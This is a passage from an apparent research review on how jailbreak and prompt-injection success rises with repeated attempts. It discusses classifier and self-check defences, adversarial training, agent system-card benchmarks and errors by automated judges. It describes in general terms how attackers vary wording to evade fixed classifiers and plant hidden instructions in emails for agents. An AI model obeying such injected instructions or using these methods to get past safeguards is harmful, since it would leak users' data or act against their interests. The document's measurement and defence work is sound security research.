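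Hughes and colleagues did not test classifiers that screen inputs or outputs, which they left to future work. In the online discussion, they said they expected such classifiers to change the slope significantly. No published curve yet appears to cover thousands of Best-of-N attempts against a classifier.

*Depth, Not Breadth* provides the best available comparison, with 100 attempts on each of 100 HarmBench requests against several open models. That is too few attempts to estimate an exponent, but enough to show that some defences protect much better than others against a repeated attack.

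One of them, SemanticSmooth, makes five paraphrases of a request and takes a vote on the results. Under the study's stronger attack, it cut the success rate per attempt from 50% to 33% on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But the number of requests broken within 100 attempts fell only from 95 to 93 on the Llama model and from 96 to 92 on the Qwen model. This looks like a small shift, with c at about 1.5. The defence worked much better on Gemma-2-9B, where the number fell from 97 to 54. The experiment favoured the defence, because the vote used the undisguised request, which a real defender would not have.

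#### Asking the model to check itself

SAGE, another defence in the study, instructs the model to assess a request before answering it. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of 28, from about 50% to 1.8%. The number of requests jailbroken within 100 attempts fell from 96 to 22.

A shift can't explain these figures. If SAGE had divided every p by 28, the attack would still have broken at least 48 requests. That minimum applies if about half the requests had always succeeded before the defence and the rest never had. Each request in the successful half would then have a p of 3.6%, and 97% of them would break within 100 attempts. Only 22 broke, so SAGE must have protected most requests far more than others. 100 attempts are too few to show whether the protected requests had become impossible to break or just very hard.

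Some of the remaining successes came from randomness in the defence. With SAGE, the model assesses the request and answers it in one response, so each new attempt also gets a new safety verdict. In separate experiments, setting the temperature to 0 cut the number of jailbroken requests from 17 to 1 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12 to 0 on Gemma-2-9B. Without a defence, the same change cut the number only from 98 to 86 on Qwen and from 97 to 74 on Gemma.

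SelfDefend, which screens requests with a separate model that always runs at temperature 0, was much less sensitive to the change. On the same two models, the numbers fell from 20 to 16 and from 21 to 17. A defence whose verdict can vary between attempts gives an attacker a second source of randomness to exploit, so a fixed verdict should leave more requests with a p near zero. The researchers measured only the effect on attacks, not the added delay or how many harmless requests were refused.

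#### Changing the input between attempts

A classifier with no randomness always gives the same verdict on the same input, so resending a blocked input will never work. This puts a ceiling on the success rate of an attacker who only resends the same input. An attacker who changes the input gets a new verdict each time and may eventually find a version that the classifier misses.

*Depth, Not Breadth* compared attacks with fixed and varied wording on Llama-3.1-8B, defended by Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B classifier. Within 100 attempts, the attack succeeded on 13 of 100 requests with fixed wording and 57 with varied wording. Without the classifier, it succeeded on 95 and 99 respectively, so varying the wording mattered mainly because of the defence.

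Another classifier gave less protection against random text changes as the number of attempts grew. The success rate was 56% of the undefended rate with one attempt and 88% of it with 100 attempts. A shift would produce this pattern, because both curves approach 100%, but so would a modest fall in the exponent. The result does rule out a low ceiling on that attack's success rate.

The share of individual attempts that a defence stops is a poor guide to how well it protects against repeated attempts. On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and LlamaGuard stopped 95.6%, so LlamaGuard let through about 20 times as many. But within 100 attempts, the attacker broke 12 requests protected by SAGE and 10 protected by LlamaGuard, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

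### Adversarial training and attack computation

In adversarial training, developers attack a model and then train it on the attacks, often for many rounds. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation this takes for the attacker and the defender in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They worked mostly with classifiers, which label text instead of writing it, to compare models from 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting spam and judging whether film reviews were positive.

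The success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, both before and after adversarial training. In one spam test, an attack that used a millionth of the computation spent on the model's original training succeeded about 50% of the time. After a small amount of adversarial training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

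For every model size in the spam test, when the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep the success rate at 2% with less than double the computation. If the attacker's computation has to grow as D^s, where D is the defender's computation and s is less than 1, then a hundredfold increase in D raises the attacker's requirement less than a hundredfold. With s at 0.5, for instance, the attacker would need ten times as much.

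Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same level of robustness, and attacking them took more computation. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it. Without safety training, however, larger models were sometimes no more robust than smaller ones.

The training also protected mainly against attacks like those it used, which added text to the end of a prompt. Larger models were fairly robust when the text appeared slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted attacks that put it at the beginning.

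These results show a shift in the amount of computation needed, but they can't give the exponent in N because the main attack improves its text step by step, so its attempts aren't independent. Anil and colleagues also found that training moved the curve for many-shot jailbreaking without changing its exponent, but the horizontal axis of that curve was the number of examples in one prompt. Whether adversarial training changes the exponent for independent attempts is still an open question.

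#### Later training stages

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that more training doesn't always make a model harder to jailbreak. The study tested Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests broken within 10 queries by two attacks. One picks a disguise for the request at random from a fixed list, and the other uses a second model to revise the prompt.

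| Training stage | Random disguise | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on example answers | 50% | 42% |
| Then trained on preferences between answers | 67% | 75% |
| Then trained on tasks with checkable answers | 90% | 79% |

The model was most robust after the first stage of further training and became somewhat less robust with each later stage. Safety training also had mixed effects. In a small Qwen3 model, it cut the success rate of the revised-prompt attack from 98% to 75%, but raised the success rate of an attack that used the model's gradients from 36% to 67%.

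Ten queries are too few to tell whether the curve shifted or its slope changed. But these figures do show that one kind of training can make a model harder to break with one attack and easier with another, so a curve measured with a single attack may not describe the defence in general.

### The gap between attacker and target

More capable models may also be harder to jailbreak, if they are better at recognising what an attacker wants. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using more than 600 pairs of models in which one tried to get the other to give harmful answers. They allowed up to 25 attempts on each of 50 HarmBench requests and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

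For most targets, the success rate followed a sigmoid in the capability gap. The median curve was

log(S/(1 − S)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

where S is the success rate. The gap, δ, is the attacker's score minus the target's, after converting both from percentages to log-odds. When attacker and target are equally capable, δ is zero and the success rate is about 31%. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam. Against a target that scored 80%, the formula gives a success rate of about 9%.

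Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers of fixed ability, including people, will become less effective as models improve. That depends on attacks staying similar, because stronger attacks moved the curve in the attacker's favour and made it steeper. The target model's capability also didn't fully explain its robustness. The Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, perhaps because of unusually heavy safety training, while later Llama models returned to the general trend.

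The shift and the steepening are both in a curve plotted against capability, with the budget fixed at 25 attempts. The results suggest that a larger capability advantage for the target lowers p. They don't show whether p falls by the same factor for easy and hard requests, so we can't use them to predict the exponent in N.

### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) compared two much newer systems, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, on 7,826 harmful requests. A later revision added Fable 5.1. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the answer was harmful.

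Two of the attacks, tree search and persuasion, were run on all three target models. In tree search, an attacker model writes several prompts, keeps the most promising and develops them further, for up to three steps. In the persuasion attack, the attacker model rewrites the request once and gets no feedback. The target models sometimes returned nothing, so Franco also calculated success rates using only the attacks that got a response.

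| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attacks | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion, all attacks | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Attacks that drew a response | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Tree search, response received | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, response received | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 resists tree search better than Opus 4.8 almost entirely because it more often returns no response. How much this helps against repeated attacks depends on whether the same requests go unanswered every time. If Fable 5 failed to respond to a random 44% of attempts, p would fall by a factor of only about 1.8, which would barely slow a persistent attacker. If it never responded to the same 44% of requests, ASR@N could not exceed 56%. Franco did not repeat the full attacks on each request, so either is possible.

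More than half of the initial successes came at the first step of the tree search (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). Further steps brought diminishing returns, as Franco concludes, but this doesn't mean that success was close to a ceiling. In the earlier Beta example, 43% of the successes within three attempts come on the first, yet the attack would eventually break every request. Three steps, each with several prompts, are far too few to estimate an exponent.

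The strongest sign that newer defences do more than shift the curve is how unevenly they protect different topics. Across the two attacks, requests for help with software exploits succeeded about 22% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. For psychological manipulation, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was nearly 46%, the highest for any topic and model. In the 2024 experiments, roughly the same requests were hard to get past most models. These three models have largely different weak points, so dividing every p by the same number could not turn one model's pattern into another's.

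Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the least robust overall. This may be partly because Franco used a newer attacker model against it than against the other two. Franco has not rerun the Fable 5 tests with that attacker.

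## Repeated prompt injection against AI agents

Much of the newest data on repeated attacks comes from tests of prompt injection. For example, an email might contain hidden instructions for an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attack succeeds if the agent forwards them when the user asks for a summary of the inbox.

Anthropic reports how often such attacks succeed after different numbers of attempts in its system cards, the safety and capability reports it releases with new models. The latest of these models are about two years newer than those tested in the original Best-of-N experiments.

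These tests use *scenarios* instead of requests. Each scenario combines an ordinary task for the agent with a harmful action the attacker wants it to take.

### Why developers report several attempt counts

An attacker can repeat a prompt injection by sending the same email to a thousand people whose agents will read it, or by sending many different emails to one company's agent until one works. In the first case, if p averages 0.2%, about two agents will obey, so the single-attempt rate is enough to estimate the damage. In the second case, the attacker's chances depend on ASR@N, which a single-attempt rate doesn't determine.

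Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results for both cases after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic also warns that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses will probably do better than the tests suggest.

Older tests have also become too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, explains that the company dropped its previous benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the same problem with common robustness tests. OpenAI responded by training a model to attack its other models.

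### Fixed attacks and trained attackers

Most of the tests in Anthropic's cards come from Gray Swan, the security company behind Cygnet. Its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark uses attacks from a public arena where thousands of experts tried to break leading models. Gray Swan kept a subset of attacks that had worked on several models, not just the original target, and ran them against each new model.

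The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which replaced ART in Anthropic's cards, works much like ART. Gray Swan built it with several developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The July 2026 version has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, about 40 for each. The agents write code, use software tools or operate a computer through a graphical interface, and the attacker tries to make them do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or making a payment.

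When attacks come from a fixed list, no attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, which is close to what the derivation of the power law assumes. But the list is finite, and if none of its attacks can work in a scenario, more attempts from it won't succeed. ASR@N can therefore level off even if an attack outside the list would succeed.

Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which uses search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve at breaking models. In Anthropic's tests it gets 200 attempts at each scenario.

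Shade does much of its learning from failures before the test begins. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. Anthropic says the attacker still refines its attacks in response to the model, so its 200 attempts may not be independent. Anthropic thinks the test favours the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the exact system they face and risk detection with each attempt.

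### Success rates with fixed attacks

The table shows results from the two fixed benchmarks. The last column gives the success rate expected at the largest budget if every scenario had the same p and attempts were independent. Anthropic published the ART results as charts, and the figures for Opus 4.5 come from press reports.

| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 | 15 | 100 | Expected at largest budget if p were equal |
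|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI (July) | 3.1% | – | 20.0% | – | 38% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI (July) | 0.5% | – | 5.5% | – | 7% |
| Opus 5, IPI (July) | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – | 3% |
| Fable 5, IPI (September) | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | – | 9% |
| Opus 5, IPI (September) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – | 6% |
| Fable 5.1, IPI (September) | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – | 1% |

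GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 variants in the July comparison. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, the other two variants. The most robust model from another company was Muse Spark in July, at 16.5%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in September, at 9.2%.

#### Checking the Opus 4.5 figures

If each attempt had a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario in the ART benchmark, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after 10 attempts (1 − 0.953^10) and 99% after 100 (1 − 0.953^100). The reported rates are 34% and 63%.

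The gap is small at 10 attempts, but at 100 attempts 37% of scenarios remain unbroken, compared with the 1% expected if all were equally vulnerable. Variation in p lowers ASR@N for a given average p, so a shortfall this large suggests that some scenarios are much easier to break than others.

The figures also look roughly like a power law. −log(ASR) is 3.06 at 1 attempt, 1.09 at 10 and 0.46 at 100, so the slope on logarithmic axes is 0.45 between the first two points and 0.37 between the last two. Both are within the range of exponents from the 2024 text experiments.

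But three points can't establish a power law, and a very different curve fits them better. It's the curve that would result if the listed attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and p were 7.5% in all the others. Like the power law, it has two adjustable numbers.

| Budget (N) | Reported | Power law through the first and last points | 37% of scenarios impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
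| 10 | 33.6% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | no measurement | 84% | 63% |

The second curve also has slopes of 0.45 and 0.37, although it has no power-law tail. Real scenarios won't divide so neatly into two groups, but a ceiling is plausible in a test with a fixed list of attacks. The two curves' predicted success rates for an attacker with 1,000 attempts differ by 21 percentage points.

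#### GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Claude models

The same check gives a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had a 3.1% chance of success in every scenario, an attacker would succeed in 38% of scenarios within 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured 20%. A chance of about 14% in 22% of the scenarios and zero in the rest would fit the data, but so would many other mixtures. Two measurements are enough to show that difficulty varies, but not to determine the shape of the curve.

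The check is nearly uninformative for Opus 5 in July because rounding could explain most of the gap between the predicted and measured rates. Equal vulnerability implies a 3.0% success rate after 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%. But Anthropic rounded the single-attempt rate to 0.2%, and a true rate of 0.15% would imply 2.2% after 15 attempts.

The September figures for Opus 5 are weak evidence for a power law, even though the slope of −log(ASR) is 0.22 both from 1 to 10 attempts and from 10 to 15. When success is this rare, the slope depends mostly on how low the single-attempt rate is. A set of identical scenarios, each with a 0.4% chance of success per attempt, would have a slope of 0.23 from 1 to 10 attempts, despite having no hard tail. At 15 attempts, the identical scenarios would give 5.8% and the measured rate is 4.8%, a small difference for a test with 37 scenarios.

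Fable 5.1's curve rests on even less evidence. Anthropic reports five successful attacks in 7,124 test runs, a rate of 0.07%. The success rates at 10 and 15 attempts are almost exactly 10 and 15 times that, as they would be if every scenario were equally hard. But five successes are far too few to establish this, and the breakdown by type of task suggests that difficulty varies. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases where the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% of coding cases and no tool-use cases.

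### Success rates with a trained attacker

Shade's results allow the same check with more attempts. For each model, Anthropic gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts. The table covers tests with extended reasoning and no added safeguards.

| Model and setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Expected if p were equal |
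|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | 17.7% | 70% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10% | 45% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.0% | 58% | 100% |
| Opus 5, coding (July) | 0.56% | 33% | 68% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.1% | 50% | 100% |
| Opus 5, computer use (July) | 0.54% | 7% | 66% |

Every row falls well short of equal vulnerability, the last one most of all. The computer-use test made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total. About 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario, where p was about 7.5%. The other 13 scenarios had no successes, but 200 failures in a scenario can rule out only a p above roughly 1.5%.

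The type of task can matter as much as the model. According to press reports on the Opus 4.6 system card, from February 2026, the success rate of prompt injection in coding tasks was 0% after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, the rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

These figures can't show whether Shade improves during a test. The attempt success rates are averages over all 200 attempts, so if Shade does improve, its first attempt succeeds less often than the table suggests.

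The *BrowseSafe++* tests provide clearer evidence of learning. With an average p of 1%, 64 independent attempts would reach a success rate of at most 47%, no matter how difficulty varied between scenarios. The attackers reached 65% against GPT-5.5. If the starting rate of under 1% is for a single attempt by the same attackers, they must have become more effective over repeated attempts. A curve from such a test therefore reflects how fast the attacker learns as well as how p varies.

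#### Adding safeguards

Shade's results also show that a safeguard can stop most attempts and still fail against a persistent attacker. Anthropic's products use *probes*, which inspect the material an agent has retrieved and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In September, Gray Swan tested them against a stronger version of Shade, which it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. For Opus 5, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 91% to 18%, but the attacker broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts both with and without them.

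A shift, meaning a defence that divides every p by a similar number, should produce this result. A p of 18% is more than enough for an attacker with 200 attempts to succeed. Against the older, weaker attacker, the same probes cut the number of broken scenarios from 27 to 11, because p was already low enough for a further reduction to matter.

A stronger set of safeguards, called auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In September's tests of agents that use a web browser, Fable 5.1 followed an injected instruction at least once in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. But each scenario had only 10 attempts, and Anthropic had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7. An attacker who could practise against auto mode might do better.

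### Changes between system cards

Differences between the system cards' results do not reliably show a trend across models, because the tests changed too. Attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts in July and 4.8% in September. Between the two tests, Gray Swan enlarged the IPI benchmark to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios.

Anthropic had also begun to require outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. When one of these classifiers flags a request as a possible cyber risk, the system passes it to the older Opus 4.8. This made little difference to Fable 5.1's success rate on the IPI benchmark, but a large one to the coding results with the original version of Shade. With the same attacker and scenarios, the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27 of 40, with Opus 4.8 answering 57%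 of the requests.

Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the attacks aimed at Fable 5.1, so the published attack success rate of 9.26% mostly measures Opus 4.8, the older model. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Gray Swan also found an error in the earlier tests, in which runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had allowed the models to reason before acting. For Opus 5 in computer use, the rate reported as "without thinking" rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in September, after the correction and the change to the classifiers.

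#### How the choice of attacks affects the results

Gray Swan built its fixed benchmarks from attacks that had already succeeded against several models, so the average p is probably higher than it would be for typical attacks. Models that took part in the competitions also tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than other models, because people wrote the attacks with those models in mind. Anthropic marked Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable for this reason in July, and by September it had stopped reporting results for models that the competitions had targeted.

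Anthropic acknowledges that a low rate on a fixed benchmark can also give false reassurance, because a model may resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. On the same 40 coding scenarios, with reasoning on and no probes, the share of successful attempts against Sonnet 5 rose from 0.3% with the old version of Shade to 19% with the stronger new one. Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1 against the old version and less robust against the new one, although Opus 4.8's answers contributed to the results for both systems.

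Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the results for Fable 5.1 no longer describe the company's newest model.

### Whether the power law extends to prompt injection

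The system cards strongly support the weakest meaning of "general", that repeated attempts substantially increase success. With fixed attacks, going from 1 attempt to 15 multiplied the success rate by about 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 for Opus 5. The exceptions are tests in which no attack succeeded, such as Shade's 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 4.5 in computer use with reasoning on.

Whether the rise follows a power law is still an open question. In almost every test with enough successes to tell, difficulty varies greatly between scenarios, which is one part of the mathematical explanation for a power law. But this variation produces a power law only if the hardest scenarios have the right distribution, and we can learn very little about those scenarios from 15 or even 100 attempts. In the one case with a hundredfold range of budgets, a curve that levels off at a ceiling fits better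 than a straight line.

The cards' results neither support nor refute a common exponent. Between the smallest and largest budgets, the slope of −log(ASR) is 0.41 for Opus 4.5, 0.28 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.22 for Opus 5 in September. These values differ, but at such low success rates the slope mainly reflects the first attempt, and the Opus 4.5 figure comes from a different benchmark.

Developers could make the question much easier to answer by publishing the number of successes and attempts for each scenario. Shade already makes 200 attempts at each one, so these counts would show how p varies between scenarios, at least down to about 1%. Testing the tail below that would take thousands of attempts per scenario, and enough new attacks that success doesn't level off just because the list runs out.

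## How judging errors and mismatched comparisons distort the curve

Every success count depends on the judge. A *false positive* is a harmless response that the judge flags as a jailbreak. A judge that makes this mistake once in 1,000 harmless responses would barely affect a single-attempt test. But with 1,000 attempts per request, it would wrongly count about 63% of unbreakable requests as broken (1 − 0.999^1,000), and with 5,000 attempts, more than 99%.

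### How false positives bend the curve

Suppose a judge catches every harmful response but also flags a share ε of harmless ones. An attempt passes without a flag only if the response is harmless, with probability 1 − p, and the judge makes no mistake, with probability 1 − ε. The chance that N attempts all pass is therefore (1 − p)^N (1 − ε)^N. The second factor is the same for every request, so the measured failure rate is

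F(N)(1 − ε)^N

where F(N) is the true failure rate. If F(N) is a power law, the measured rate is a power law multiplied by an exponential. Halder and colleagues fitted exactly this form, with a decline rate u that here would be about equal to ε. An exponential term can therefore come from the judge, as well as from a real floor in p or a limited test set.

False positives can also hide a ceiling on the success rate. This could happen in the earlier example, where 30% of requests were impossible to jailbreak and the rest followed a Beta distribution, if the judge had a false-positive rate of 0.03%.

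| Budget (N) | True ASR@N | Measured ASR@N | Power law with exponent 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| 30 | 41% | 42% | 40% |
| 100 | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| 300 | 58% | 62% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 72% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 98% | 85% |

Up to 1,000 attempts, the measured rates stay within 1.5 percentage points of a power law, although the true curve is levelling off. A test with 159 requests could not detect a difference this small. Extrapolating the power law to 10,000 attempts would give a forecast of 85% success, when the true rate is 67%.

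A power law could appear without any jailbreaks. In an earlier example, half the requests had a p of 10%, a quarter had 1%, and so on, which gave an exponent of 0.30. If the model refused every time but the judge's false-positive rate varied between requests in the same way, the measured curve would be identical.

Missed jailbreaks distort the curve's shape less. A judge that catches only half of the harmful responses halves every p, which shifts the curve without changing the exponent. The exponent changes only if the share the judge misses depends on how hard the request is.

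### Why late successes are less reliable

False positives make up a growing share of new successes as the number of attempts rises, even if the judge's error rate stays the same. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in programming tasks, where automatic tests act as the judge and sometimes pass faulty code. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later successes come from harder tasks, where a pass is more likely to be a mistake.

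*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for this effect in mathematics problems. If a judge flags 1 in N attempts on a request, the share of those flags that are false is

(N − 1)ε/(1 − ε)

If the judge's false-positive rate ε is 0.1%, about 10% of its flags are false when it flags one attempt in 100, and about half are false when it flags one in 500. When it flags one in 1,000, false positives alone would account for every flag. Human experts who rechecked a sample of accepted solutions also found more errors in solutions to problems that had needed more attempts.

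The end of a jailbreak curve, which matters most for estimating the hard tail, is therefore also where judging errors matter most.

### Human review in the Best-of-N study

Because repeated sampling compounds judging errors, Hughes and colleagues used automatic filters to remove common kinds of false positive before people reviewed the flagged responses. These included very short answers, answers that mostly restated the request, and answers in which the model was trying to decode the altered text.

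Review can't undo the effect of stopping each run at its first flag. If each attempt has a small probability p of producing a genuine jailbreak and a small probability ε of producing a false flag, the probability that the first flag is genuine is about p/(p + ε), regardless of the maximum number of attempts. This is 50% for a request with p equal to ε and 9% for one with p a tenth of ε.

The reviewed success rate therefore levels off below 100% even if every request can eventually be jailbroken. This explains the false plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Without review, the same false flags would have made the curve rise too fast.

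Hughes and colleagues suggest resuming each run after a reviewer rejects a flag. This would solve the problem, but a person would have to check flags throughout the attack. In their study, reviewers also saw only flagged answers, so they couldn't find harmful ones that the judge or the filters had missed.

### Biroli's audit of two judges

Biroli hand-labelled 500 answers from the smaller Qwen model, without seeing the verdicts of two automated judges, to measure how often those judges were right. The sample included answers flagged by both judges, by only one, and by neither. Biroli left out 37 unclear cases and weighted the rest by how common each group was.

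Only 14% of the answers Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier and 88% for answers both judges flagged. But of the harmful answers that at least one judge caught, the HarmBench classifier flagged only 30%, while Granite Guardian flagged 85%.

Both judges probably missed many more harmful answers. Three of the 96 labelled answers that neither judge had flagged were harmful. At that rate, the 3.8 million unflagged answers in the full run would include about 119,000 harmful ones, compared with about 29,000 among the flagged answers. This estimate rests on only three cases, but even 1%, the low end of Biroli's 95% interval, would mean about 38,000.

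Granite also wrongly flagged answers more often on the hardest requests. On the 20 hardest, only 2 of 97 labelled answers that Granite alone had flagged were harmful, and Biroli puts its false-positive rate there at about 1.4%. At that rate, an unbreakable request has a 76% chance of being counted as broken within 100 attempts. A single correction for the whole test set would be too small for these requests, because the best-fitting overall rate was only 0.3%.

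#### What survived a change of judge

Biroli repeated the analysis with three sets of grades for the same answers. The median p below comes from the fitted distributions.

| | Granite | HarmBench | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median p, Qwen 3B | 4.6% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Median p, Qwen 7B | 1.2% | 0.23% | 0.12% |
| Unbroken after 10,000 attempts, Qwen 3B | 0 of 400 | 5 | 39 |
| Unbroken after 10,000 attempts, Qwen 7B | 4 of 400 | 25 | 43 |

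The choice of grades greatly changed the measured risk, with the smaller model's median p falling by a factor of about 90 from the most lenient set to the strictest. It also changed the order of the two models. On a typical attempt, the smaller model was easier to jailbreak under Granite's grades but harder under the other two sets. Neither order shows which model is safer, because the attack used a different noise level for each. The smaller model's early exponential decline also disappeared under HarmBench's grades.

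The conclusions about the curve's shape held up better, including the larger model's rising exponent and the advantage of Biroli's curve over a power law. This is good evidence that Granite's errors alone don't explain the bend. However, both judges are automated, and the audit covered only the smaller model.

### How much judging errors inflate success

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a more damaging result for Best-of-N attacks: four automated judges did only slightly better than chance on a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers. The researchers compared the judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack.

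Here, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the many plain refusals. The result therefore shows how well judges sort doubtful cases, and doesn't mean that they are guessing on typical answers. But the doubtful cases decide whether a hard request counts as broken.

In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for judging errors and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. This is reasonable if each request has one flag, but it lowers the rate too much if requests have several. With a precision of 14%, there is a 78% chance that at least one of ten independent flags is right.

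*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) accounted for false positives by estimating the chance that at least one flagged answer was really harmful. This lowered success rates considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling still did much better than a single attempt. False positives often affected repeated sampling less than the single-attempt baseline, because most of the successful runs contained several harmful answers.

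Repeated attacks therefore succeed more often, even after correction. The evidence is less certain for the hard tail, because flags on the same request aren't independent. If a judge misreads one kind of harmless answer, it may do so every time that answer appears, and ten flags are then little better evidence than one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, but this helps only if someone checks them.

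### Partial and useless answers

A looser definition of success raises the curve even when the judge makes no mistakes. Hughes and colleagues counted incomplete answers as successes, Biroli counted partial or degraded ones, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled answers without considering whether the information was correct. An attacker who needs a complete and accurate answer would succeed less often than any of these curves show.

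It's hard to test how much worse a model's answers are after a jailbreak, since few people can safely check whether instructions for a weapon would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, then jailbreaking them and marking the answers. Attacks with similar success rates differed greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced it only slightly, while attacks that rewrote the request cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

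Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy less in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. On average, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack on classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. The loss may be larger on longer tasks, since a preliminary test with an AI agent found an average loss of 40%.

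These results come mostly from fixed disguises and instructions, so we can't infer from them how useful the answers from a Best-of-N attack are. Random misspellings might make a request harder to understand, but an attacker can keep trying until a better answer appears. If a fixed share of harmful answers were useful, a stricter standard would divide every p by the same number. If hard requests also produced worse answers, the stricter standard would lower the exponent too.

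### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of jailbreak success often make the same mistake as a medical trial that judges a new treatment better by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

Each success rate can be treated as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests are of interest and what the attacker may do. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the experiments measure them accurately. Accurate measurement needs test requests that represent the harm in question and a judge that applies the intended standard.

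#### One attempt against 392

One of their examples is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. It gave a success rate of 89% for "generation exploitation", which varies how a model samples its answers, and 31% for GCG, which optimises an adversarial text.

For generation exploitation, the researchers drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the judge graded it. For GCG, they optimised the text for 500 steps and then drew a single answer. The success rate for generation exploitation is therefore roughly ASR@392, while the rate for GCG is ASR@1.

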